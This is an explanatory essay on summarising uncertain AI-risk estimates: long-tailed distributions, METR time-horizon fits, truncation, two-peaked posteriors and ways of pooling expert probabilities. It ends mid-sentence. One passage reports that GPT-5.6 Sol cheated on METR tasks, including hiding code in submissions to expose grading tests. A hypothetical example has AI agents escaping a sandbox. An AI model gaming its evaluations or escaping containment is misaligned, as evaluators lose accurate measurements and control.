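Suppose a company uses a network to screen requests to a chatbot for signs of a planned cyberattack. The requests it lets through have an average predicted probability of 0.1% of being malicious. If the network is well calibrated on those requests, about 1,000 in a million will be malicious. To estimate the damage, the company also needs to know how often the chatbot gives useful help, how often that help leads to a successful attack, and how much each attack costs. A posterior over the network's weights contains no information about these quantities, so they need their own distributions in a model like the cyber model of Murray and colleagues. The screening network would supply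 only one of that model's inputs.

Even that input would need separate testing. The best calibration errors in the table, measured on ordinary test questions, are 2% to 3%, at least 20 times the predicted rate of 0.1%. By the rule of three, someone would have to check about 3,000 accepted requests and find no malicious ones to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Attackers can also change their wording until the network accepts it, so good calibration on past requests may not last.

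Ensembles could be useful when a language model supplies the risk estimates, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did for most of the scenarios in the cyber model. Retraining the language model several times and getting estimates from each version would show how much they depend on randomness in training. But all the versions would be trained on much the same text, so they could all give similar wrong estimates of the number of attackers, and detecting that error would require data on real attacks.

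## Long tails: when the mean leaves the mode behind

Distributions of time horizons, death tolls and cyberattack damage often have a long upper tail, which can pull the mean far above the mode. Two standard distributions show how large this gap can get.

### The lognormal distribution

When many independent factors multiply together, the logarithm of the result is a sum, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The quantity itself is then roughly lognormal. If its natural logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, then

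mode = exp(m − s²)

median = exp(m)

mean = exp(m + s²/2)

The median is exp(m) because half of the probability lies below m on the logarithmic scale. The mode is lower than the median because converting the density back to the original scale divides it by the value itself, which favours small values. The mean is higher than the median because exponentiating stretches the upper half of the bell curve more than it shrinks the lower half. The mean is exp(1.5s²) times the mode, and this ratio grows very quickly with s.

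| s | 95% interval, as a factor either side of the median | Mean ÷ median | Mean ÷ mode | Probability below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 1 | 7 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 1.35 | 14 | 2.5 | 15 | 75% |
| 2 | 50 | 7.4 | 403 | 84% |
| 3 | 358 | 90 | 729,000 | 93% |

When s exceeds about 1.35, the mean is above the 75% quantile, outside the middle half of the distribution. This was the case for the human experts in the cyber-risk model.

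The top row matches the error bars that METR has historically reported for time horizons, about a factor of two in each direction. At that width the mean is only 20% above the mode, so the choice of summary hardly matters. It matters a great deal when the interval covers a factor of 10 or more in each direction.

### The Pareto distribution

A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but a Pareto distribution may not. If a Pareto distribution has a minimum of 1, the probability of exceeding x is 1/xᵏ, where k is the *tail exponent*. A smaller k means a thicker tail. The mode is 1, the median is 2^(1/k), and the mean is k/(k − 1) if k is greater than 1.

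With a tail exponent of 1.1, the mode is 1, the median is about 1.9 and the mean is 11. About 93% of the probability lies below the mean. Half of the mean comes from values above 1,024, which occur on average once in 2,048 draws.

At an exponent of exactly 1, the mean is infinite. Half of the probability lies between 1 and 2, a quarter between 2 and 4, an eighth between 4 and 8, and so on. Each step halves the probability but doubles the values, so every step adds the same amount to the mean, about 0.69, and there is no last step. With an exponent of 1.1, each step adds about 7% less than the one before, which is just enough to keep the total finite. Below 1, each step adds more than the one before. (A forecast of when general AI arrives can lack a finite mean for a simpler reason, which is that it might never arrive.)

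### Why sample averages usually fall short

Suppose an analyst doesn't know the distribution and estimates its mean by averaging 100 draws. With a tail exponent of 1.1, there is a 95% chance that none of the draws exceeds 1,024. The expected average is then about 5.5, half of the true mean. In the other 5% of samples, a single draw above 1,024 adds at least 10 to the average, and often far more. The average is correct over all possible samples, but the analyst has only one, and it will probably give too low an answer.

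Collecting more data helps little. In large samples from this distribution, the average is below the true mean about ten times out of eleven. More draws make the shortfall smaller but no less common. Halving the typical error takes about 2,048 times as many draws, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite.

The usual standard error, s/√N, doesn't reveal the problem. Any sample has a finite standard deviation, even if the distribution's variance is infinite. A sample that misses the rare huge values will have a low average and a small standard deviation, so the estimate looks most precise when it is far too low.

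Pasquale Cirillo, in a section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), calls quantities with a tail exponent of 1 or less "trivially not predictable". When the exponent is between 1 and 2, he writes, the average can settle so slowly that forecasters often can't get enough observations. He also cites the statistician Nassim Taleb's rule of thumb, which treats anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as practically unpredictable. If losses from AI incidents have a tail like this, the average of past losses probably underestimates the mean.

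### How a time horizon depends on the slope

METR's time horizons can have a very long tail because of how METR calculates them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the S-shaped success curve as

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the length of the task, a measures the model's ability, and b is the slope, or how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% success rate the log-odds are zero, so log₂(horizon) = a/b. METR writes the same curve with the horizon as one of the fitted numbers, which gives the same answer.

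Dividing by b is risky when b is small and uncertain. A hypothetical model with a = 2 and t measured in hours would pass 88% of 1-hour tasks.

| Slope b | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 5.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16 hours |
| 0.3 | 75% | 102 hours |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1,024 hours |
| 0.1 | 85% | about 1 million hours |

A horizon of 1,024 hours corresponds to passing 80% of 8-hour tasks, and a horizon of a million hours corresponds to passing 85%. The January suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026), so a success rate measured on them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

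Now suppose the analyst knows that a is 2 but thinks the slope is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The log horizon exceeds x whenever the slope is below 2/x, which has a probability of 2/x, so the log horizon follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1. The most probable horizon is 4 hours and the median is 16 hours, but there is a 10% probability that the horizon exceeds a million hours. The horizon has an infinite mean, and so does its log.

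Any distribution for the slope with some density at zero, flat or not, gives the log horizon an infinite mean, however small that density is. This is a technicality if the data practically rule out slopes near zero, because only slopes that nobody finds credible make the mean infinite. But it is a real problem if the data leave nearly flat curves plausible, and averages from a simulation of the horizon will then vary widely from run to run.

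### What makes the slope uncertain

METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions shows how much the slope of the fitted curve affects the 50% horizon. METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. A steeper drop in success on very long tasks would correct this, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR says that the data don't meaningfully constrain the right-hand tail of the curve.

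A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test AI research. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, so METR suspects that the result mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

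Adding long tasks shortens the tail. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

Another remedy is to fit one slope for all AI models. In METR's comparison, this version best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It implies a horizon of roughly 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6. Since every model's results help determine the common slope, a nearly flat curve is no longer a serious possibility.

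Nguyen and Fithian started from the common slope but dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For 26 AI models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Their versions of the curve predicted unseen results better on all 12 measures. On a flat stretch, a small improvement in ability moves the horizon a long way, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, for tasks longer than any in the current suite. An estimated horizon of hundreds of hours depends entirely on the curve's shape in that range.

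They also suggest plotting the model's ability, a, when it is unclear what the horizon means. This avoids converting ability into hours, which creates most of the tail, but an ability score means little to someone who wants to know what work a model can do.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard tools. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it.

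METR usually counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the horizon once leaving out the attempts that involved cheating and once counting them as successes. The last three columns of the table come from lognormal distributions that match both ends of each interval, not from METR.

| Cheating attempts | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Lognormal mode | Lognormal median | Lognormal mean |
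|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | 19 | 385 | 1,700 |
| Count as success | over 270 | none published | – | – | – |

METR does not consider any of its three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several long tasks that would have helped constrain the slope. This is probably why the second interval extends to 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work.

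The lognormal fit for that interval is only an assumption, and an imperfect one. It treats a bootstrap interval as a credible interval, and METR's estimate of 71 hours falls at the fitted curve's 16% quantile. Even on a logarithmic scale, the interval is lopsided in a way no lognormal curve can match, extending a factor of 5 below the estimate and a factor of 160 above it. A curve that joins two halves of bell curves with different widths at 71 hours on the logarithmic scale matches the estimate and both ends of the interval. It has a mode of about 34 hours, a median of 71 and a mean of about 2,050.

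Between these two curves, the median changes by a factor of five but the mean by only a fifth, because both curves have the same upper interval limit of 11,400 hours. The mean still isn't reliable, because 41% of it in the lognormal fit comes from horizons above that limit. The interval fixes the probability of those horizons at 2.5% but not how far they extend, so a thicker tail there could raise the mean to almost anything.

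A long tail can also dominate an average over different methods. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to the first row's lognormal distribution and 10% to the second row's. The median horizon rises from 14 hours to 15, while the mean rises from 16 hours to about 186.

This evidence doesn't justify planning around a horizon of 186 hours, let alone 1,700. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on its other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. In a Bayesian analysis, that background knowledge belongs in the prior, and a prior that made a horizon of several years very improbable would remove most of the tail. A bootstrap has no prior, so it can't exclude such horizons when the remaining data allow them.

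### Later measurements

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a news report that, on a suite with longer tasks, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The news report also said that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and "about a working week" doesn't show how wide the uncertainty is.

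A reanalysis later that month suggests that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's fit treats as known, and the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of the adjustments METR tried in March had lowered them.

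The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. We would expect this from an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor, because the factor cancels when we compare models. But ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could still be wrong if the people who timed the harder tasks were also more skilled.

### Unknown variance and infinite losses

Infinite means also matter for catastrophic losses. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman used them in an argument about climate change. He started from the premise that we have only limited data from which to estimate the variance of the outcomes.

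The mean of a lognormal distribution is very sensitive to its spread. If the median loss is 1, the mean loss is exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm. That is 1.6 when s is 1, 90 when s is 3, and about 5 × 10²¹ when s is 10. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that s is 10 would add about 5 trillion to the mean.

More data make large values of s less plausible, but the expected loss is still infinite for any finite amount of data unless the prior makes large values of s extremely improbable. After n observations, the likelihood of a very large s shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/sⁿ, while the mean loss grows as exp(s²/2), which eventually outgrows any power of s.

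Weitzman's own version, the dismal theorem, is about welfare. In a standard economic model, an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. When the variance is unknown, the probability of near-zero consumption doesn't fall fast enough to offset that rise. The expected benefit of setting aside a little for the future is then infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer.

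William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate costs, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be thick, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If people's welfare has a floor, or consumption can't fall to zero, the expected loss is finite. Taken literally, the theorem also implies that society should pay almost any price to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does.

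Nordhaus's reply is a good reason not to take the infinite result literally. It is less effective against the weaker claim that the expected loss depends mostly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has seen. Weitzman accepted that a real calculation needs some limit on how bad things can get, but argued that the answer is very sensitive to where that limit is set.

The same arithmetic applies to models of losses from AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the compound Poisson process, a model that insurers use. In this model, catastrophes occur at random at a steady rate, and each causes a loss drawn from some distribution. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the mean loss per event. If that mean is infinite, so is the expected annual loss, however rare the events are.

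In the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues describe, losses follow an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With a mean of $1 billion, the chance that an event costs more than $20 billion would be about one in 500 million. Anyone who chooses this distribution has practically ruled out extreme losses before looking at any evidence. They extend the model beyond this case, and are most concerned about catastrophes that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some people write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. This could extend the known part of the tail, though the underwriters' figures would still be judgements.

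### Cutting off the tail

Real losses have limits. A death toll can't exceed the number of people alive, about 8 billion. *Truncating* a distribution means removing everything above a limit and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. The mean of the truncated distribution is always finite, but it may depend heavily on the limit. The table shows this for Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1.

| Upper limit | Mean, tail exponent 1.1 | Mean, tail exponent 1 | Mean, tail exponent 0.8 |
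|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 5.5 | 6.9 | 12 |
| 1 million | 8.2 | 13.8 | 59 |
| 1 billion | 9.6 | 20.7 | 248 |
| None | 11 | infinite | infinite |

With an exponent of 0.8, raising the limit from a million to a billion more than quadruples the mean. The limit hardly affects the median, which is about 2 for every limit in the table when the exponent is 1.

Truncation is easier to defend when the limit is a fact about the world, such as the size of the population, than when the analyst picks it because the results above it look absurd. The lognormal fit for GPT-5.6 Sol has a mean of about 1,700 hours. Truncating it at 11,400 hours lowers the mean to about 1,040, and truncating it at 2,000 hours, roughly one working year, lowers it to about 450. Anyone who publishes a truncated mean should therefore publish the limit too.

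The mean also depends on what happens to the probability above the limit. Truncation spreads it over the smaller values, as if the extreme cases were impossible. *Capping* instead counts anything above the limit as equal to it. Capping the same fit at 2,000 hours gives a mean of about 716 instead of 450. For a death toll, capping is usually the right choice. If a fitted curve gives some probability to more than 8 billion deaths, it is sensible to treat those cases as ones where everyone dies, but truncation would discard them.

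### Can anyone forecast a fat-tailed quantity?

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that single-number forecasts of such variables are a mistake, and that ordinary scientific methods are not enough for managing tail risks. Their example is COVID-19. An epidemic multiplies as each infected person infects others, so small differences in the rate of spread lead to enormous differences in the number of deaths. On this view, policy should be based on the properties of the tail rather than on a forecast of the death toll.

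They were responding to John Ioannidis and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that forecasts of the epidemic had failed. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data and wrong assumptions, among other causes, and thought forecasters could fix some of these problems. They too recommended modelling the whole distribution instead of concentrating on point estimates, but added that anyone who considers extreme outcomes should do so for every kind of impact. A lockdown, for example, might also have a small chance of doing very great harm.

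So both sides distrust single numbers, and they differ mainly over how much a forecast can still contribute. The forecasters have some mathematical support, because quantiles exist even when the mean doesn't. For a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the 95% quantile is about 15, and 10,000 draws are enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 4%. With an exponent of 0.8, the mean is infinite but the 95% quantile is only about 42. A forecaster can therefore state the probability that a loss will exceed a given size without knowing the mean loss.

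Taleb and colleagues have the stronger case when the threshold is far beyond anything in the data. No draws fall in that region, so the probability depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A quantile also doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Two systems could have the same 95% quantile for annual damage even if the worst 5% of outcomes were ten times as damaging for one as for the other.

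Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs an expected loss, and can get a finite one by capping in advance the losses they count. An insurer that covers damage from AI incidents up to $10 billion has a finite expected payout whatever the shape of the tail. Anyone responsible for damage above $10 billion has to estimate the rest of the tail.

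## Several peaks and divided experts

A long tail moves the mean away from the mode, but the distribution still has a single peak. When there are two peaks, the mean, median and mode can all mislead, each for a different reason.

Suppose a company tests AI agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. If the sandbox has a certain flaw, agents escape in about 60% of runs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If it has no flaw, they escape in about 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The posterior for the escape rate has two bell-shaped peaks, and the probability of the flaw determines the weight of each.

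| Probability of the flaw | Mean escape rate | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 31.4% | 6.1% | 4% |
| 51% | 32.6% | 49.7% | 4% |
| 80% | 48.8% | 58.4% | 4% |
| 85% | 51.6% | 58.9% | 60% |

In the first two rows the mean is about 32%, although the chance that the true rate lies between 20% and 40% is less than one in 50,000. So 32% is almost certainly wrong as an estimate of the rate, but it is still the right probability that an agent will escape on the next run.

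When 2 percentage points of probability move from one peak to the other, the median rises from 6.1% to 49.7%, while the mean rises by about one point. The halfway point of the distribution falls in the gap between the peaks, so weak evidence can move the median across that gap.

The mode stays at 4% even when the flaw is 80% likely, because it depends on a peak's height, not its weight. The height of a bell curve is its weight divided by about 2.5 times its standard deviation, so a wide peak is lower than a narrow one of the same weight. Here the wide peak needs more than five sixths of the weight to be taller than the narrow one.

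The effect can be much stronger. If the peak at 4% has a weight of 30% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the peak at 60% has a weight of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, their heights are in the ratio 0.3/0.5 to 0.7/10, or 0.6 to 0.07. The lighter peak is then more than eight times as high, so someone who reported the mode would give an escape rate of 4% when the rate is probably around 60%. On a logarithmic scale, where the density is multiplied by the rate itself, the ratio becomes 2.4 to 4.2 and the mode moves to the peak at 60%.

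None of the three numbers describes this posterior well, and neither does a variational fit that covers only one peak. The one-line summary "Probably about 60%, but with a 30% chance that it's about 4%" describes it much better.

### Two ways to get 50%

Groups of experts can produce the same problem. Everyone on one panel might give a catastrophe a 50% chance, while on another panel half the members say 1% and half say 99%. An outsider who trusts all the members equally should accept the same bets after hearing either panel, because the average is 50% in both cases.

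The panels differ in how much further research is worth. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a safeguard that is certain to prevent it costs $40 billion. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss without the safeguard is $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying on either panel's advice.

Suppose one camp in the divided panel is right, and a research project could show which. If the 99% camp is right, we buy the safeguard for $40 billion. If the 1% camp is right, we don't, and accept an expected loss of $1 billion. The average cost falls from $40 billion to $20.5 billion, so the research is worth up to $19.5 billion. The unanimous panel has no such dispute to settle.

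Research can still be useful when everyone gives the same estimate. If a coin has already landed under a cup, everyone will put the chance of heads at 50%, but lifting the cup will show which side is up. To judge what research is worth, we also have to ask how far each person expects it to move their own estimate.

Some real groups average about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event, the audience's mean probability that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, so at least some people gave middling answers, but an audience could produce these two figures whether it broadly agreed or was deeply divided. The audience had chosen to attend an event on this subject, which probably explains much of the gap between its answers and those of AI researchers.

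### Three pooling rules

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people. The median is the middle answer. The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n people's odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds, the logarithmic average that turned two neural networks' 90% and 1% into 23%.

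In an invented example, five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The product of these odds is 0.0000012, and its fifth root is 0.065, which corresponds to a probability of 6.1%. The table also shows what happens when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
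|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest answer becomes 0.001% | 23.2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Highest answer becomes 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The expert who said 90% accounts for 18 of the 23.2 points in the arithmetic mean. Lowering the lowest answer to zero would barely change that mean, whereas extreme answers at both ends affect the geometric mean of odds. The median stays the same if the highest answer rises or the lowest falls.

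### The case for averaging odds

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because the arithmetic mean wastes information from people who have good grounds for a very low estimate. Suppose an outsider says 10% and an insider with privileged information says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases, but the geometric mean of odds is 1.04% if the insider says 0.1% and 0.33% if the insider says 0.01%.

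He also has evidence from forecasts whose outcomes are known. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean. A later test used about 850 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and compared the methods by *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138.

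These differences are small. Giving more weight to recent predictions improved every rule by 0.013 to 0.016, roughly twice the gap between the best rule and the worst. Sevilla thinks the choice of weights matters much more than the choice of rule. He finds that the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than 3 percentage points when most answers lie between 10% and 90%.

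Sevilla's theoretical argument, which he regards as weaker support than the test results, concerns new evidence. Suppose two experts say 1% and 10%, then agree that a new discovery multiplies the odds by 10. Their probabilities rise to 9.2% and 52.6%. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling before or after the update gives the same answer, 25.1%. Statisticians call this property *external Bayesianity*. The arithmetic mean lacks it, giving 36.8% if we pool first and 30.9% if we update first.

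The objection that the arithmetic mean is inconsistent is weaker still if we believe that one of the two experts is right but don't know which. The discovery is then also evidence about which expert is right. It was more likely if the 10% expert is right, so that expert's weight should rise from half to 63.5%. With the new weights, the average of the updated probabilities is 36.8%, the same as pooling first, so the arithmetic mean is inconsistent only if we don't update the weights.

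*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean using the same two experts, one at 10% and one at 1%, and a listener who knows nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, the predictive probability is 5.5%.

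Sevilla accepts this for some cases. He uses the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as forecasts that assume different routes to advanced AI. If a panel includes badly calibrated outliers, he would remove them, or use the median if that isn't possible. When asked about extinction risks that varied by many orders of magnitude depending on which distribution was fitted to the same data, he again preferred the arithmetic mean, because a high mean is a warning that a fat tail could dominate the risk, and the priority is then to rule out that tail. He would publish the median alongside the mean.

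Whether to average the experts' odds or their probabilities depends on why they disagree. If they are answering much the same question with different pieces of evidence, averaging the odds combines what they know. If they rely on rival theories, at most one of which is right, averaging the probabilities is better.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran this tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions). They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and could win prizes for persuasive arguments.

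Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the answers on AI as medians. The 88 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The median of the 29 AI experts was 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the experts' was 0.02%, 200 times as high.

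The other pooling rules would be awkward here because a single answer can dominate them. For 2030, one superforecaster's initial answer was 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would raise the arithmetic mean to at least 0.25%, or 2,500 times the group's median. At least one superforecaster answered exactly zero, which makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers. These extremes don't affect the median, but the median also hides a lot of disagreement. For 2100, the highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

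Months of argument changed few minds, so it might help to give more weight to the better forecasters, if we could identify them. For questions beyond 2030, the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting the other participants' answers. The experts in the top fifth by this score had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters.

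This is weak evidence that the risk is low. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. A follow-up by the institute found no meaningful relationship between experts' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

How a question is asked can matter more than any pooling rule. The institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and about 1 in 30 million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

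### Sceptics and the concerned

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people from the two ends of this disagreement. The median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1% among the "sceptics" and 25% among the "concerned".

Suppose for simplicity that the camps are the same size and everyone gives their camp's median. The arithmetic mean is then 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. The median could be any number from 0.1% to 25%, and one extra person in either camp would move it to that camp's figure. The choice of rule hardly matters for most geopolitical questions, but here the arithmetic mean is seven times the geometric mean of odds.

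The arithmetic mean is probably the better choice for this panel, because the two camps seem to have incompatible pictures of how AI will develop, not just different samples of the evidence. But the mean of 12.6% gives each camp half of the weight, which is hard to justify. If the concerned camp gets 10% of the weight, the mean falls to 2.6%. Anyone who publishes 12.6% should therefore also publish the two camps' figures, 0.1% and 25%, and the weights.

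The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. It found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, which could be a reason to give their estimates less weight. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, so familiarity with its ideas doesn't show that someone's estimate is right.

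### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest panels come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has since 2016 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

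The mean in this survey was three times the median for only some of the questions, though people often repeat the claim without that qualification.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Year | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 15.7% | 5% | 3.1 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 16.2% | 5% | 3.2 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 14.4% | 5% | 2.9 |
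| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 20.5% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 19.4% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Future AI advances | 2024 | 18.3% | 10% | 1.8 |

The answers about losing control are too high to be consistent with the others. A catastrophe caused by our inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, but chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the means in 2023 differed by 3.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2. Describing a specific way a catastrophe could happen probably makes it seem more likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because four versions of the question all had medians of at least 5%. This is fair if it means only that the typical researcher doesn't dismiss the risk.

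The last row comes from the survey after the 2023 one, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report that gives the survey's main results, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication.

The median for the main question doubled between the two surveys, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. This looks like a milder version of the jump in the sandbox example. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so there are probably few answers between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents say 10% or more. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the peer-reviewed version of the study that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending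 on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% across the three wordings of the extinction question. A modest shift in opinion could therefore double the median, and the rise in the mean is a better guide to the size of the shift.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response. If the people who didn't respond would have given an average of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6.3%. Portfolio also reports that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list.

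### Estimates that answer different questions

Pooling makes sense only if everyone is estimating the probability of the same event. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several recent estimates from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

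The average of 10%, 50% and 70% is 43%, but this isn't the probability of any particular event. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown, and that condition alone makes a large difference. If there were a 40% chance of no regulation or slowdown, and the risk were 5% otherwise, the overall risk would be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5%, or 31%.

These people are also not a random sample. Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that works on AI risk. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interviewers approached people through their own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

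A lower threshold for catastrophe can also make a panel appear more pessimistic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

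### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

The spread of a panel's answers measures how much the researchers disagree, not how uncertain each of them is, so it shouldn't be read as a posterior. The 1,321 answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points. The standard error of the mean, 0.6 points, shows only how precisely the survey measured the average opinion.

To see the difference, return to the escape rate of an AI agent and suppose that two experts each give a full distribution. In one panel, the experts' means are 10% and 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 2 points. In another, both experts have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If we average the two distributions in each panel, the mean is 20% both times, and the standard deviation is about 10 points both times. The general rule is

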